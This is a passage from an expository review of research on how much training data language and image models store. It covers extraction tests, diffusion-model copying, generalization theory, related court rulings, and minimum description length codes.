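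Further tests with the Pythia models measured the ratio on several kinds of text. The search never found a prompt shorter than the target for random strings, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. It did find shorter prompts for almost half of the famous quotations with a model of 1.4 billion weights, and for a larger share with larger models, in line with Carlini's results.

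However, the ratio can be high even when the model has not stored the text it produces. A chatbot asked to count from 1 to 1,000 turns a prompt of a few tokens into thousands of tokens of output because it can count. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this case but set it aside, since they are mainly interested in creative works.

The threshold of 1 is also too low. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, three years after Meta released the model. They found a 22-token prompt that made the remark very likely, giving a ratio of 1.05. They had loosened the test for success because prompts that the original code accepted often failed to produce the target. The prompt contained several of the remark's words, just as the 4-token prompt for the line from *Hamlet* contains "to be".

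A prompt can carry more information than the text it produces, even if it has fewer tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each freely chosen token can carry about 15 bits, while a token of ordinary English needs about 4. Four freely chosen tokens can carry 60 bits, more than the roughly 48 that a typical 12-token sentence needs. By this estimate, the ratio would have to be nearly 4 to guarantee that the prompt contains less information than the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for stricter thresholds, such as the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same string, but use 1 in their experiments.

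The test can also err in the opposite direction. The search tries only some of the astronomical number of possible prompts, so it may miss a shorter one. The measured ratio is therefore a lower bound on the true ratio.

### Does producing a passage prove that the model stored it?

Morris and colleagues object to the whole approach because people can get a language model to output almost any string. A model that adds two numbers correctly may never have seen that sum. The simplest case is asking the model to repeat a text. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked a chatbot version of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, to repeat Wikipedia passages, it copied 70.1 per cent of the passages from its training data exactly and 70.6 per cent of those it had never seen.

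Predictable text causes the same problem in the standard test. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with duplicates removed, then ran the prefix test on both the training passages and 10,000 unseen ones. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage from a 32-token prompt. The extraction rate fell as the training set grew, levelling off above zero at almost exactly the rate for unseen passages. Morris and colleagues conclude that, for large training sets without duplicates, generalization explains all successful extractions.

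Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that Morris's group did not remove near-duplicates, so some of the "unseen" passages may have differed from training passages by only a few words. If so, a model could complete them from memory, and equal rates would show only that widely copied text was equally common in both sets. Even if Morris and colleagues are right about their data, their conclusion does not apply to *Harry Potter*. Removing duplicates also removes the kind of text that models memorize most, and no model could guess thousands of consecutive words of a novel.

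The objection shows that an extraction rate means little without a comparison. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues made such a comparison with OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether its continuation matched the original text exactly.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | Rate expected for unseen passages |
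|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Predictability alone would account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions when continuations are 10 tokens long, but almost none when they are 50 tokens long. The small remaining rate at 50 tokens came from a single passage that was thought to be unseen but was in the training data. Short matches are therefore poor evidence of storage, although some studies have counted matches as short as five words.

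The book studies included comparisons of this kind. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran their test on Llama models with novels published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to passing. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely continuation had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It passed only in four short areas with widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel from July 2025 on their four commercial models, and none could continue even its opening.

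Another check is to vary how often a text occurs in training. Repetition should make a stored text easier to recover, but it should not help a model guess an unpredictable text. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that their adapter stored more of a planted random number the more often it appeared.

The evidence about repetition is weaker for published books, because outsiders seldom know how many copies of a passage a developer used in training. The seven largest models that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested had all memorized the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and those passages contain famous lines that many websites quote. This pattern fits the repetition explanation but is only a correlation.

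### What a failed extraction leaves open

A failed extraction shows only that one procedure did not recover the text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts, using the same weights. Coverage of *Great Big Beautiful Life* stayed at zero apart from the copyright notice, so the longer prompts did not make all text easy to guess.

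Refusals can also hide stored text. Ahmed and colleagues recovered only 4 per cent of *Harry Potter* from GPT-4.1 because the model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. They note that this does not show that the model lacks the later chapters, and further runs extracted other memorized text from it.

The results also depend on the threshold for success. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues set theirs at 0.1 per cent to be safe, but text outside the training data scores so low that a much lower threshold can still distinguish memorized text from lucky guesses. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set a new threshold for each of four books. They scored a recent book by the same author, which could not have been in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, and used its highest score as the threshold for the older book. For *The Hunger Games*, they used the 2025 prequel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after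 removing its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe.

These thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which means that encoding even the most predictable 50 tokens of the unseen books with the model took about 70 to 90 bits, compared with 10 bits at the old threshold. By the new standard, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*.

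The evidence is weakest for passages just above the threshold, because one recent book imperfectly represents everything the author might have written. But most of the result held when Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues required scores 100,000 times higher. The figure for *The Da Vinci Code* fell only to 55.6 per cent.

Very little of this text would appear in normal use. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a program making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of producing it once. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, sampling could recover only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. A company could therefore show that users are unlikely to see most of a book, even though its model holds information about more than half of it.

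A model can also hold information about a passage it cannot reproduce. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, the prefix test recovered none of the training passages, yet a membership inference test on the same model distinguished them from unseen passages with an F1 score of 0.97.

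## Looking for stored images in diffusion models

Researchers who look for stored text can check whether a model's output matches the original token for token. An exact-match check on images would miss nearly every copy. A 512 × 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel, and each number typically has 256 possible values. If every number in a copy is off by one, the copy looks identical to the original even though none of the numbers match.

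Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a distance instead. The group, which included Carlini, scaled the numbers to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

distance = √(sum of squared differences ÷ number of values)

The group counted a training picture as extracted if the model produced a picture within a distance of 0.15 from it. For comparison, a copy that is off by one shade at every pixel is 0.004 from the original, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02.

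Two pictures can be close without one being a copy of the other, as any two photographs of a clear blue sky are. This was the biggest problem with CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 tiny training pictures of animals and vehicles. Even at a distance threshold of 0.05, nearly all the images flagged as copies were blue skies or green landscapes. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked whether the nearest training picture was unusually close compared with the rest of the training set. One false match was 0.06 from its nearest training picture, but many others were about as close. A real copy was slightly farther from its nearest training picture, at 0.07, but almost every other training picture was more than 0.2 away. The rest of the training set serves as a baseline for how much resemblance to expect by chance, much as a reference model does for text.

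The threshold also excludes some outputs that people would worry about. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognizable one, but the nearest training pictures were more than 0.3 away, so it did not count.

### Extracting pictures from Stable Diffusion

The researchers mainly targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 890 million weights. They started from the 350,000 training pictures with the most near-duplicates, since repetition makes memorization more likely, and used the captions as prompts. For each caption, they generated 500 pictures from different random noise, 175 million in total. Different noise normally leads to different pictures, so if the same picture keeps appearing, the model has probably stored it.

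A program searched each batch of 500 pictures for a group of at least ten that all nearly matched one another. Many unrelated pictures seemed to match because they shared a grey background. To prevent these false matches, the program cut each picture into 16 tiles and judged each pair of pictures by the tiles that differed most. The researchers then compared the repeated pictures with the training set.

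They found 94 training pictures within the threshold. Looking through the 1,000 likeliest candidates by eye for other near-copies brought the total to 109.

Fifty-eight per cent of the extracted pictures were photographs of a recognizable person. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" alone produced a portrait at a distance of 0.031 from the one in the training set.

According to the paper, the training set has 160 million pictures. As raw pixels they take up about 126 terabytes, and the model's 890 million 16-bit weights take up 1.8 gigabytes, so the data-to-weights ratio is about 70,000 to one. The 94 pictures are one in 1.7 million of the training set, or one for every 3,700 captions tried. The developers' records imply at least 300 million distinct pictures, which would raise the ratio and shrink the 94 pictures' share of the training set. But the search covered only about 0.2 per cent of the training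 pictures, so that share is a lower bound on what the weights hold.

The same method recovered 23 pictures from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights, using 1,000 captions. Imagen also reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, each of which appeared there only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual training pictures. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset, as one would expect from a capacity budget.

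The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern less well. The researchers trained 16 models, each on a random half of the collection, and generated about a million pictures. Half of CIFAR-10 takes up 77 megabytes as raw pixels, so a model with more than 20 million 32-bit weights, as models of this kind usually have, is larger than its training data. Yet the search recovered 1,280 pictures, or 2.5 per cent of the collection. A membership inference test on similar models identified 71 per cent of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. The weights therefore held information about far more pictures than the models readily produced.

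### What later studies found

The extraction counts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, are now dated. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) described a search that needs less computation. It relies on the fact that after a single denoising step, a caption tied to a stored picture often gives a sharp image, while most captions give a blur. Webster also found "template" copies, in which the model reproduces a picture except for one region, such as a shop's photograph of a furnished room with a different carpet.

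| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 |

These are counts of successes from unequal searches. For DeepFloyd and Midjourney, Webster only reused captions that ranked highly on Stable Diffusion 1. Still, the number of exact copies fell much more than the number of template copies between the two versions of Stable Diffusion. A shop may publish thousands of pictures of one room with different carpets, and a program that looks for duplicates of whole pictures can miss them.

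Reliable memorization rates for newer models are hard to find. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that verified pairs of captions and memorized pictures "remain limited" for SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, so the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on 51 of Webster's pairs for their experiments. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) studies only template copying in Stable Diffusion 2, because exact copying is much rarer there.

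*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) provides the best evidence on newer models. Its prompts were 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirt" with a word or two of description added, rather than training captions. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 of the phrases produced at least one recognizable template, and "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. The same phrases also produced copied elements on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, though to a lesser extent. The paper gives examples but no rates for these newer models, so it doesn't establish how common template copying is in them.

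Some outputs combined several sources, such as a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. Comparing whole pictures by distance would not detect this kind of copying.

Fine-tuned models leak more of their training data, as expected when the training set is tiny. Many people adapt an image generator to an artist's style with a handful of pictures and then post the adapted model online. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025) amplified the difference between the noise estimates of the original and adapted models, which steered generation towards the pictures used for fine-tuning. They recovered about 20 per cent of those pictures in most cases.

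More stored images could be recovered even from the old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) added noise to a picture, had the model remove it without a caption, and repeated this thousands of times. In one run, the picture kept changing until it became a room with a yellow chair, then stayed that way for over 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search found near-duplicates of the room on the web, and earlier researchers had traced the same scene to repeated training pictures. Ordinary sampling rarely produces such pictures.

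### Why a perfect fit would produce only copies

Most outputs of an image generator are not copies, which is surprising given how developers train it. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why a model that fitted its training objective perfectly could only reproduce training pictures.

The model sees a noisy picture and must estimate the clean one. During training, every clean picture comes from a finite set, so the best estimate is a weighted average of the pictures in that set. Each picture's weight depends on how likely it is to have been the source:

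weight of a training picture ∝ exp(−squared distance to the noisy picture ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the squared distance is the sum of squared differences. Suppose two training pictures are at squared distances of 100 and 110. When σ² is 50, their weights are about 52 and 48 per cent, and the estimate is a blend. When σ² is 1, the nearer picture has over 99 per cent of the weight. Each denoising step moves the output towards the nearer picture, which increases that picture's weight at the next step. By the time the noise has gone, the output is a single training picture.

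A diffusion model that fit its training data as closely as possible would only copy it. A model can therefore produce new images only by falling short of its training objective, and a close fit to the data is not necessarily a sign of abstraction.

### Where new pictures come from

How much a diffusion model copies depends heavily on the amount of training data. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on sets of faces with no picture in common, then gave both networks the same starting noise. With up to 100 training pictures each, the networks copied pictures from their training sets. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of training pictures. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which no longer resembled any picture in either set.

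This is much better evidence of shared structure than any compression ratio, because neither network could have produced the face they share by storing one of its own pictures. But it does not show that what the networks learned is correct, because two networks of the same design can make the same mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that on some artificial images, their networks retained patterns suited to photographs even where these made the results worse.

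Kamb and Ganguli trace the novelty in simple image networks to two limits of their design. Each pixel's estimate depends only on the patch of the picture around it, and the network applies the same rule at every location. With only the second limit, the network could produce nothing newer than a shifted copy of a training picture. With both, it can draw on different training pictures for different parts of the output, producing a mosaic of patches.

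They worked out the best possible estimate under these limits and used it to predict individual outputs of trained networks from the starting noise. On four standard image collections, the median r² (1 means a perfect prediction) was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network design. It fell to 0.77 on CIFAR-10 for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. The theory also accounts for pictures of people with the wrong number of limbs, since late in the process no patch is large enough to show how many limbs a person has.

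Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, derived a condition for when such a model copies. Let N be the number of training pictures, and let I be the average number of bits that a pixel's limited view of the noisy picture gives about the original. Picking one picture out of N takes log₂ N bits, so:

- if I is greater than log₂ N, the model copies
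- if I is less than log₂ N, the model generalizes

Identifying one of 50,000 pictures takes log₂ N = 15.6 bits. A view that supplies 10 bits leaves about 49 candidates, and the pixel is a blend of them, while a view that supplies 16 bits leaves only one. A billion pictures would raise the limit only to about 30 bits.

As the noise falls, a patch of a given size reveals more about its source, so the patch must shrink to stay below the limit. In one test, a patch 7 pixels wide worked best. A patch 15 pixels wide restored a training picture perfectly but a new one badly, and a patch 5 pixels wide restored both poorly.

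This condition does not involve the number of weights. The models in the theory use the whole training set at every step, so they have discarded none of it, yet they still generate new images. Generating new images therefore does not prove that a model lacks its training data.

The theory has limits when applied to real generators. The proof assumes large datasets and views containing many values. Trained networks with attention matched the predictions best after 10 to 30 passes through the data, with r² around 0.9, and matched them less closely after more training. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out the effects of training.

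Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied those effects with small greyscale portraits. Their network, with 4 million weights, needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good faces, however many portraits it trained on. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per portrait in the training set. So with 1,000 portraits, the network produces good, new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000 portraits, it does so until about 3 million steps. Larger training sets still delayed copying when every step used the whole set, so the delay did not come from showing each portrait less often.

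A thousand of these portraits take up about one megabyte, while the network's 4 million 32-bit weights take up 16 megabytes. Even though the weights take up much more space than the training data, the network still generalizes if training stops in time. It avoids copying however long it trains only when the number of portraits exceeds a threshold that depends on the model. A model can therefore avoid copying because it is too small to store its training data or, if it is large, because its developers stop training early.

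### Which pictures models copy first

Repeated pictures are the easiest to extract, so removing duplicates may help. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* examines memorization when the training data has no duplicates. The researchers built 16-symbol strings from a small grammar in which some rules were more common than others. They trained models on 20,000 different strings out of about 6.4 billion possible.

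The models first learned the grammar and wrote valid new strings. With more training, they began to reproduce strings from the training set, starting with those built from common parts. Fragments of training strings appeared too often in the output before whole strings did. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on 10,000 celebrity portraits, which first reproduced faces with common combinations of features.

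Removing duplicate pictures leaves these common parts in place. That would explain why template copies outlasted exact ones in Webster's counts, since each shop photograph is unique as a whole but mostly shows the same room. Deduplication probably still helps a good deal, given how far the number of exact copies fell, but a model could still reproduce a picture that occurs only once.

Diffusion models can also memorize unusual pictures. Imagen reproduced three of them, and in Nasr and colleagues' membership tests on CIFAR-10, the most unusual training pictures were the easiest to identify. A model may contain a clear trace of an unusual picture long before it generates that picture.

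### Court rulings

Courts have disagreed about whether weights contain copies. In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' copyright claim against Stability AI, holding that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store the photographs and are not an "infringing copy". Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A week after the High Court's ruling, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorized in a language model's weights do count as copies. More recently, an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A court can judge a model's responses without deciding what its weights contain.

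## Counting the cost of the model as well as the data

Extraction can show that a model's weights hold a particular book or portrait, but it can't show how much of the model's success on its training data comes from storing examples. A raw code length can't show this either, because it leaves out the weights. The standard remedy is to add the number of bits needed to describe the model to the code length.

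### The minimum description length principle

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring how regular data are by the length of the shortest program that prints them. Grünwald illustrates the idea in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with strings of 10,000 binary digits. A very short program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times. For a string produced by tossing a fair coin, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string. A string with four times as many zeros as ones falls in between, and a code suited to those frequencies takes about 7,200 bits.

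Since no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, Jorma Rissanen proposed a practical substitute in 1978, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. A researcher chooses a limited set of candidate models and a code for describing them, then prefers the model with the smallest total:

description length = L(model) + L(data given model)

L(model) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(data given model) is the number needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe, but it may miss the points widely, and correcting those errors takes many bits. A curve with enough coefficients passes through every point, but describing the coefficients takes many bits. A fairly simple curve that misses most points slightly usually gives the smallest sum of the two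 lengths.

L(model), the number of bits needed to describe the model, depends on the code used. A researcher who chose the code after seeing the data could give a favourite model a one-bit codeword, however complicated the model was. Researchers therefore have to fix the code in advance, which amounts to stating which models they consider likely, since a codeword of k bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−k.

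### A worked example

*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) explains MDL as a problem of sending a message. Two people have copies of the same table, but one copy lacks the last column. The person with the full table must send the missing column in as few bits as possible.

Suppose the table lists 1,000 items, and the missing column gives each item one of 256 possible labels. A label takes 8 bits, so sending the column as it stands takes 8,000. The sender could instead send a model that predicts the labels, followed by any corrections:

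| What the sender uses | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | none |
| Lookup table | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | none |
| Rule that is always right | 200 | 0 | 200 | factor of 40 |
| Rule with 50 exceptions | 200 | 900 | 1,100 | factor of 7 |

The lookup table predicts every label perfectly, but it saves nothing because it contains the entire label column. A 200-bit rule that works out each label from the other columns reduces the total by a factor of 40. If we didn't count the model's size, the lookup table and the rule would look equally good, since both leave zero bits of data to send.

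In the last row, the rule gives the wrong label for 50 items. The sender needs about 10 bits to identify each of these among the 1,000 items and 8 bits to give its correct label, so the 50 exceptions take 900 bits. The message is still a seventh as long as the original column, and most of the labels follow from the rule. But it stores 50 labels exactly, and if one of them were somebody's medical diagnosis, the compression would not protect it. The sender could store up to 433 exceptions, over 40 per cent of the labels, before the message became longer than the column.

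The total doesn't show how much of the message is rule and how much is exceptions. A rule of 1,100 bits with no exceptions has the same description length as a rule of 200 bits with 50 exceptions.

It also depends on how cleverly the sender encodes things. Quinlan and Rivest suggest sending the number of exceptions first, and then a single number that picks out the right set of items from all sets of that size. For 50 exceptions among 1,000 items, this takes about 292 bits instead of 500, which brings the total down to about 890 and raises the saving to a factor of 9. The rule and the stored labels are the same as before. (The method is worse when exceptions are common. On their own example of 14 yes-or-no labels, it takes 14.9 bits, when simply listing the labels takes 14.)

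A lookup table can save bits if its entries are reused. Suppose the 1,000 rows contained only 100 different items, each appearing ten times and always with the same label. A table of 100 labels would take 800 bits, a tenth of what listing all 1,000 labels would take, even if the labels were arbitrary.

### Three ways to send a neural network

A rule in words has an obvious length, but a neural network's length can vary greatly with the code used to describe it. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same pictures, but only the sender knows the labels. The sender has trained a network that gives each possible label y a probability for each picture x. The receiver needs the same network to decode the labels.

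With a **two-part code**, the sender transmits the weights and then the labels:

two-part code length = L(weights) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The sum runs over all the pictures, and p is the probability the trained network assigns to the correct label. The simplest way to send the network is to send each weight as a 32-bit number, so a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits before any labels are sent.

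Most of that precision is wasted, and a **variational code** leaves it out. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a distribution α of plausible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β of weights that work well:

variational code length = KL(β ‖ α) + the average of −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over weights drawn from β

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(β ‖ α), is the number of bits needed to narrow α down to β. Suppose α makes 1,024 values of a weight equally likely, so that naming one value takes 10 bits. If training finds that any value in a certain block of 128 works, the sender only has to say which of the eight blocks it is, which takes 3 bits. (In practice the sender names a value in full, but uses the free choice within the block to carry 7 bits of another message.)

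With a **prequential code**, the sender never transmits the weights. The first few labels go without any model. The sender and the receiver then train identical networks on those labels, and the sender uses the trained network to encode the next block. The receiver decodes that block, both of them train on everything sent so far, and they continue in this way to the end:

prequential code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pₛ(labels in block s + 1)

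Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pₛ is the probability given by the network trained on blocks 1 to s. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sender and receiver need the same design, starting weights and training program for their two networks to stay identical. They also need the same random numbers.

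A simple counting rule can replace the network in a small example. After t binary digits, of which s were ones, the rule sets the probability that the next digit is a one to (s + 1) ÷ (t + 2). For the string 1111, the probabilities of the digits that occur are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Their product is 1/5, so the code takes 2.3 bits instead of 4. A thousand ones in a row take 10 bits instead of 1,000. For 0101, the product is 1/30 and the code takes 4.9 bits, which is more than the 4 bits needed without a model.

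The sender encodes each label before either network has trained on it, so memorizing a label can't shorten that label's code. Memorizing helps only if the same example, or a very similar one, appears later.

By the end, the receiver has both the labels and everything needed to rebuild the trained network, so the code length covers both. Researchers often estimate the network's share by subtracting the code length of the same data under the final network from the total. Yang and colleagues call this difference the prequential regret. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a related measure that uses test data for the subtraction. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the usual estimate as the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and warns that the estimate is not rigorous.

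### What the codes gave for image classifiers

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared these codes on the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Each label is one of ten classes, so sending the labels without a model takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits.

| Code | Bits to send the labels | Compared with no model | Accuracy on new pictures |
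|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 166,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 428 million | over 2,500 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, with compressed weights | over 14 million | over 83 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 89,000 | 0.54 | under 70% |
| Prequential | 45,300 | 0.27 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures come from networks in other papers and count only the weights, so the true totals are higher.

Here the weights take up thousands of times as much space as the labels, so the network had room to memorize every label. But the prequential code is barely a quarter as long as the plain list of labels, and memorizing a label can't have shortened that label's own code. The saving must come from something that pictures with the same label have in common. A data-to-weights ratio far below 1 therefore doesn't prove memorization, just as a ratio of 50,000 doesn't prove abstraction.

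The prequential figure includes the extra bits used early on, when the network predicted badly. After the first 1,000 pictures or so, the best network predicted well enough to save bits on each new label. But its earlier predictions had been so bad that the running total did not fall below that of the plain list until about 5,000 pictures. Blier and Ollivier shortened the code further by letting the sender switch between networks as the data grew.

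The variational code was surprisingly long, given that training directly minimizes its length. The networks that gave the shortest variational codes were small and inaccurate. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, later got similar lengths from variational and prequential codes on language tasks, and suggest that Blier and Ollivier's poor result may have come from their choice of variational method. If so, the 89,000 bits reflect a weakness of that method more than how much image classifiers have to store.

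### Labels that a network can fit but not compress

Researchers had already found that image networks can learn completely random labels for their training pictures with 100 per cent accuracy. Description length can distinguish this from real learning, unlike measures based only on how well a network fits its training data.

Blier and Ollivier tested this with MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits whose labels take 199,000 bits to encode without a model. Their network could fit random labels with ordinary training. They then trained it to minimize the variational code length instead. The total fell well below 199,000 bits with the true labels, and about half of it was information in the weights. With random labels, the total settled at the length needed without a model, and the weights held no information about the labels.

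A better code could not have changed this result. There are fewer than 2^L messages shorter than L bits, so only a few sequences of labels can have short messages. Whatever code the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand, it could save more than 10 bits on fewer than one in 1,000 random sequences.

An ordinary network that reproduces 60,000 random labels must store them in its weights, just as the models that Morris and colleagues used to measure capacity stored random strings. Its raw code length is near zero, but its total code length, which includes the weights, is still at least about 199,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier conclude that a network fitted to random labels has no information in its parameters and has learned nothing. That is true of the network they trained to minimize the code length, but not of the ordinary one, because storing a random label in the weights takes at least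 as many bits as it saves.

Random labels are incompressible only if each one is drawn separately. Voita and Titov trained small classifiers to tag every word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. The classifiers did not see the words themselves, only the lists of numbers with which ELMo, an early language model, represented them. For comparison, Voita and Titov gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Using ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, they got these results:

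| | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new text | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Variational code length | 163,000 bits | 267,000 bits |
| Prequential code length | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |

The classifier was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but both codes show that the random tags took far more information to learn.

But the random tags also compressed well, to a variational code about a nineteenth as long as one that treats all 45 tags as equally likely. Some of that reduction comes from some tags being more common than others, but the classifier could also store a word's arbitrary tag once and reuse it whenever the word appeared, like the lookup table with 100 entries. A data set can therefore compress well, even when the code's length includes the model, although the model has learned only a list of arbitrary facts. The classifier even did well on new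 text, because the new text mostly used the same words.

### Language models with and without their weights

Delétang and colleagues applied a two-part code to language models, using their one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia. They stored each weight in two bytes.

| Compressor | Raw compression rate | Adjusted compression rate |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
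| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Llama 2's 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, which adds 1,400 percentage points to its compression ratio on one gigabyte of text. When the weights are counted, the models in the table that predict text best have by far the worst compression ratios. The small transformer still compresses better than gzip, though it was trained on the first tenth of the text.

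These models are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any large model tested on a small amount of data. If a model's file is larger than the data, its adjusted rate can't be below 100 per cent.

Small networks can compress data well even when their weights count toward the compressed size. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained models of 0.8 to 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, then compressed a gigabyte from sources outside the training data. On sound, their best result was 49 per cent of the original size, including the weights, compared with 54 per cent for FLAC, a program designed to compress audio. The models beat the standard programs only on the types of data they had trained on.

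Counting two bytes for every weight exaggerates how much information a large model holds. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network with billions of weights, trained on only a few examples, must have a short description, even though its weights can take up gigabytes. Prequential codes have a different problem when the data are text instead of labels. They have to reproduce the exact training text, including unpredictable details that the model did not retain. In the paper's tests, with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, the prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each.

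Their solution is to send a model without sending its training data. A "teacher" network trains on real data, while the sender and receiver each hold an identical "student" network. Both students use shared random numbers to generate the same numbered series of possible training samples. The sender picks one so that the picks follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends only its number. Both students then train on that sample. Identifying one of eight equally likely candidates would take 3 bits. When the student's probabilities already match the teacher's, the sender can pick the first candidate, and the message takes almost no bits.

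For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, this code takes about one bit per weight, or 0.05 bits per training token. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights would take up 0.9 gigabytes instead of 14. Llama 2 might need more, because it trained on far more text per weight. The code's length also varies sensibly with the kind of data. For models trained on one pass through 5 billion tokens, it was short for random strings and simple repeating ones, longer for images, and longest for text. Prequential estimates, by contrast, were similar for random strings, images and text.

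The result is still an upper limit on how much information a model holds. The code describes the student, not the teacher, and its length includes information that the student learned early and later lost. Sending a model this way would take far too long in practice, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the message without producing it.

### When the model's cost can be spread over more data

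A sender who has transmitted a model once can use it for any amount of data. If Llama 2 kept its raw rate of 8.9 per cent on further text, the compressed text and the 14-gigabyte model together would be smaller than gzip's output after about 60 gigabytes of text, since 14 ÷ (0.323 − 0.089) ≈ 60. Larger models need much more text to offset their size. The version of Chinchilla with 70 billion weights takes up 126 gigabytes more than the one with 7 billion and compresses the Wikipedia text to 8.3 per cent instead of 10.2, so it would need about 6,600 gigabytes of text to make up the difference.

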